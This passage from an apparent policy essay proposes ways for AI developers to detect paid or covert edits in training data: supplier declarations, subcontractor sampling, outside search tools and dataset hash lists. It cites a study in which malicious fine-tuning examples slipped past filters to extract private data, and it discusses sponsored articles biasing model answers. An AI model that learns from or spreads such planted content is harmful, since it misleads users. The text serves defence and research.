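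None of these methods would give Model A information about the recall, because the deleted sentence was not in its training data and there is nothing to unlearn. The developer would have to train the model further on text that mentions the recall, or let the chatbot look up the repaired article.

### Have suppliers declare their interests

A developer has more power over a company it pays than over the author of a web page. Wikimedia's disclosure rule gave volunteers a clear breach to act on, and a developer could write a similar duty into its contracts:

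1. Before signing, the supplier names its owners, its affiliations and any client with a stake in the content.
2. The supplier attaches a declaration to each dataset it delivers and updates it when something changes.
3. The developer copies the declaration into the provenance record of each document it covers.
4. If a declaration is false, the developer can cancel the contract and recover its money.

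For example, a publisher selling an AI developer 50,000 medical articles might declare that a drug company sponsored 2,000 of them. The developer could leave those out, or use them and test whether the model favours the company's drugs.

Requiring declarations from suppliers would mainly add legal and administrative work. Some suppliers would refuse or charge more because they have promised their clients confidentiality. Current laws require few details about licensed data, so a developer that insisted on declarations might lose a supplier to a competitor that didn't.

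Developers who inspect the data instead of asking the questions could miss a lot. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers mixed 100 malicious examples with 5,040 ordinary ones. Most of the filter settings they tried caught none of the malicious examples, and even the best missed the majority. Those examples were part of an attack to extract private data, so the result doesn't measure how well filters catch promotion. Sponsored medical articles could be even harder to spot, because each one might be accurate.

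A dishonest supplier can lie, as hidden paid editors do. But a supplier has a legal name, a bank account and a contract, so it risks much more by lying than the Upwork sellers who open a new account for each job.

### Extend the duty to subcontractors

According to insiders, the agency Portland moved its Wikipedia work to contractors after it was embarrassed in 2012. A declaration from Portland's own staff would not have covered those contractors. A developer could require each supplier to extend the duty to declare to anyone it pays to write, collect or label the data. The supplier would keep the declarations and let the developer inspect them along with the matching invoices.

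Subcontractors can declare a sponsor only if they know about it, and many of FrontierMath's mathematicians didn't. The contract should therefore also require suppliers to tell subcontractors who is funding the work.

If everyone involved had to declare conflicts of interest, a supplier with 20 subcontractors that each hire 20 freelancers would have to collect 420 declarations. Most would probably be blank, and freelancers shouldn't have to reveal their whole client list for a job such as labeling pictures of traffic lights. It would be enough to declare clients with a stake in the content of that job.

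A developer can't check every layer of a long chain, but it can check a sample. Suppose 5 of a supplier's 100 subcontractors are hiding a client and the developer inspects 20 at random. If an inspection always reveals a hidden client, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) ≈ 68%

Inspections would miss some conflicts of interest, because a client can pay through another company. Still, the chance of being caught might make a supplier question its subcontractors more carefully.

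### Give outside investigators access

Outsiders such as WikiScanner's creator could expose hidden editors because Wikipedia's page histories were public. Almost nobody outside an AI company can search its training data in the same way.

The Allen Institute for AI has shown that searching a huge training set is practical. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of the institute's models with all 3.2 billion documents (about 4.6 trillion tokens) in that model's training data. The tool keeps a sorted index of the text, so it can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. It looks for long, unusual phrases that match word for word and shows up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on a server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage, which costs little compared with training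 a large model.

An investigator can search the same index for any phrase. Searching for "Stretegy", the misspelt heading that a sockpuppet added to the AGRA article, would show whether a dataset contains the altered version, provided the developer kept the headings. To find a deletion, the investigator could search for a neighbouring sentence and read the text around it. In the furniture company's article, this would show that the mention of the recall was missing.

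A company that keeps its training data secret could offer limited searches of it. Approved researchers would submit phrases or account names, and the company would return the number of matches, the revision numbers and any declared interests. The researchers would be free to publish what they found.

Developers would worry about exposing trade secrets and helping attackers. Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can use the published sources and filters of open models to refine their methods. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace can make copyrighted or personal material easier to find. Developers could reduce these risks by opening the search only after training, limiting queries and showing only short extracts, though this probably wouldn't reduce their fear of lawsuits.

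Carlini and colleagues propose an easier form of openness, a public list of every item in a dataset with its hash. Anyone with a copy of the altered article could then check whether its hash is on the list without seeing the dataset. But even a small change to an item changes its hash. When the researchers compared a 2018 image dataset with a 2023 download, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. For wiki text, publishing the revision number would be simpler.

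### Can anyone trace an answer to its source?

Finding a phrase in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned it there, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat their matches as causes. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes documents that support an answer from documents that shaped the model's behaviour. To show that a paid edit changed a chatbot's answer, an investigator needs evidence that the edit shaped the model.

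Even finding the supporting document is hard. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on invented encyclopaedia articles and tested whether software could identify the article behind an answer. Their method placed the right article among its top ten suggestions 52.2% of the time on average, compared with 37.3% for the best earlier method. The method is useful for choosing what to read first, but it misses the right article nearly half the time.

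In principle, researchers could measure a document's influence on a model by removing the document, retraining the model and comparing the answers. Retraining for every document would take far too much computation, so they use mathematical estimates, but these also become impractical as models grow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that the calculation was intractable at its model's scale, so the researchers searched for similar passages instead.

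Matlin and colleagues describe a test on a small model that produced toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents that seemed most responsible reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but damaged the model's general language ability. Targeting about 2% of the tokens instead cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten. Covert edits may need similarly fine tracing because a paid sentence often appears in an otherwise good article, but an edit that deletes text leaves no sentence to trace.

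### Where the comparison with wikis fails

Most web pages have no public edit history. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues, so even perfect wiki records would cover very little of such a dataset. They also wouldn't cover every copy of a Wikipedia article. If another website republished the furniture company's article in 2021, the developer could repair the original and still train on the copy.

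Developers can partly make up for this by comparing copies of the same page from different dates and treating newly added user comments with more caution, as Graf and colleagues suggest. They could also use Wikipedians' judgements of other websites. English Wikipedia's list of sources rates only a few hundred sites, but Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org* describes a tool with reliability information on more than 70,000. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) describes software that predicts a site's reliability from how editors use it in references. The software scored about 0.80 out of 1 for English and similar large languages and 0.65 for medium-sized ones. Both approaches rate whole websites, so they would give a respected newspaper's sponsored article the same rating as its best reporting.

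Volunteers also don't patrol training sets. People fix Wikipedia because they can see the mistakes and know that other readers will see the corrections. Even if a company published its training data, few people would clean it for free. Spending one minute on each of the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMoTrace would take about 53 million hours, or nearly 27,000 years of full-time work for one person. Paid reviewers could check only samples, or the documents linked to a known network.

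Because AI companies keep their training data secret, Wikipedia's volunteer administrators can't know which companies to warn when they uncover a network whose edits may have been used in training. The companies would have to check for themselves. A public list of articles altered by confirmed paid networks, with the dates of the damage and the repair, would be an inexpensive remedy, though this too is an inference. Developers could compare the list with their records without revealing what they had trained on.

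Contributor records create a privacy risk. Older page histories contain the IP addresses of people who edited without an account, and a developer's database would include them. Wikimedia sometimes hides an account name or an edit summary because it contains personal information, but a developer's copy could still show it. The House committee's demand for editors' data shows that governments could also demand these records from developers.

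Developers could reduce the risk by replacing names and IP addresses with random codes and keeping the key separately. Hashing IPv4 addresses would not be enough, because there are only about 4.3 billion and a computer can try them all. Developers should also check regularly for anything Wikimedia has hidden and delete it from their own records. Wikimedia Enterprise's signals already show whether a revision's text, editor name or comment is still visible.
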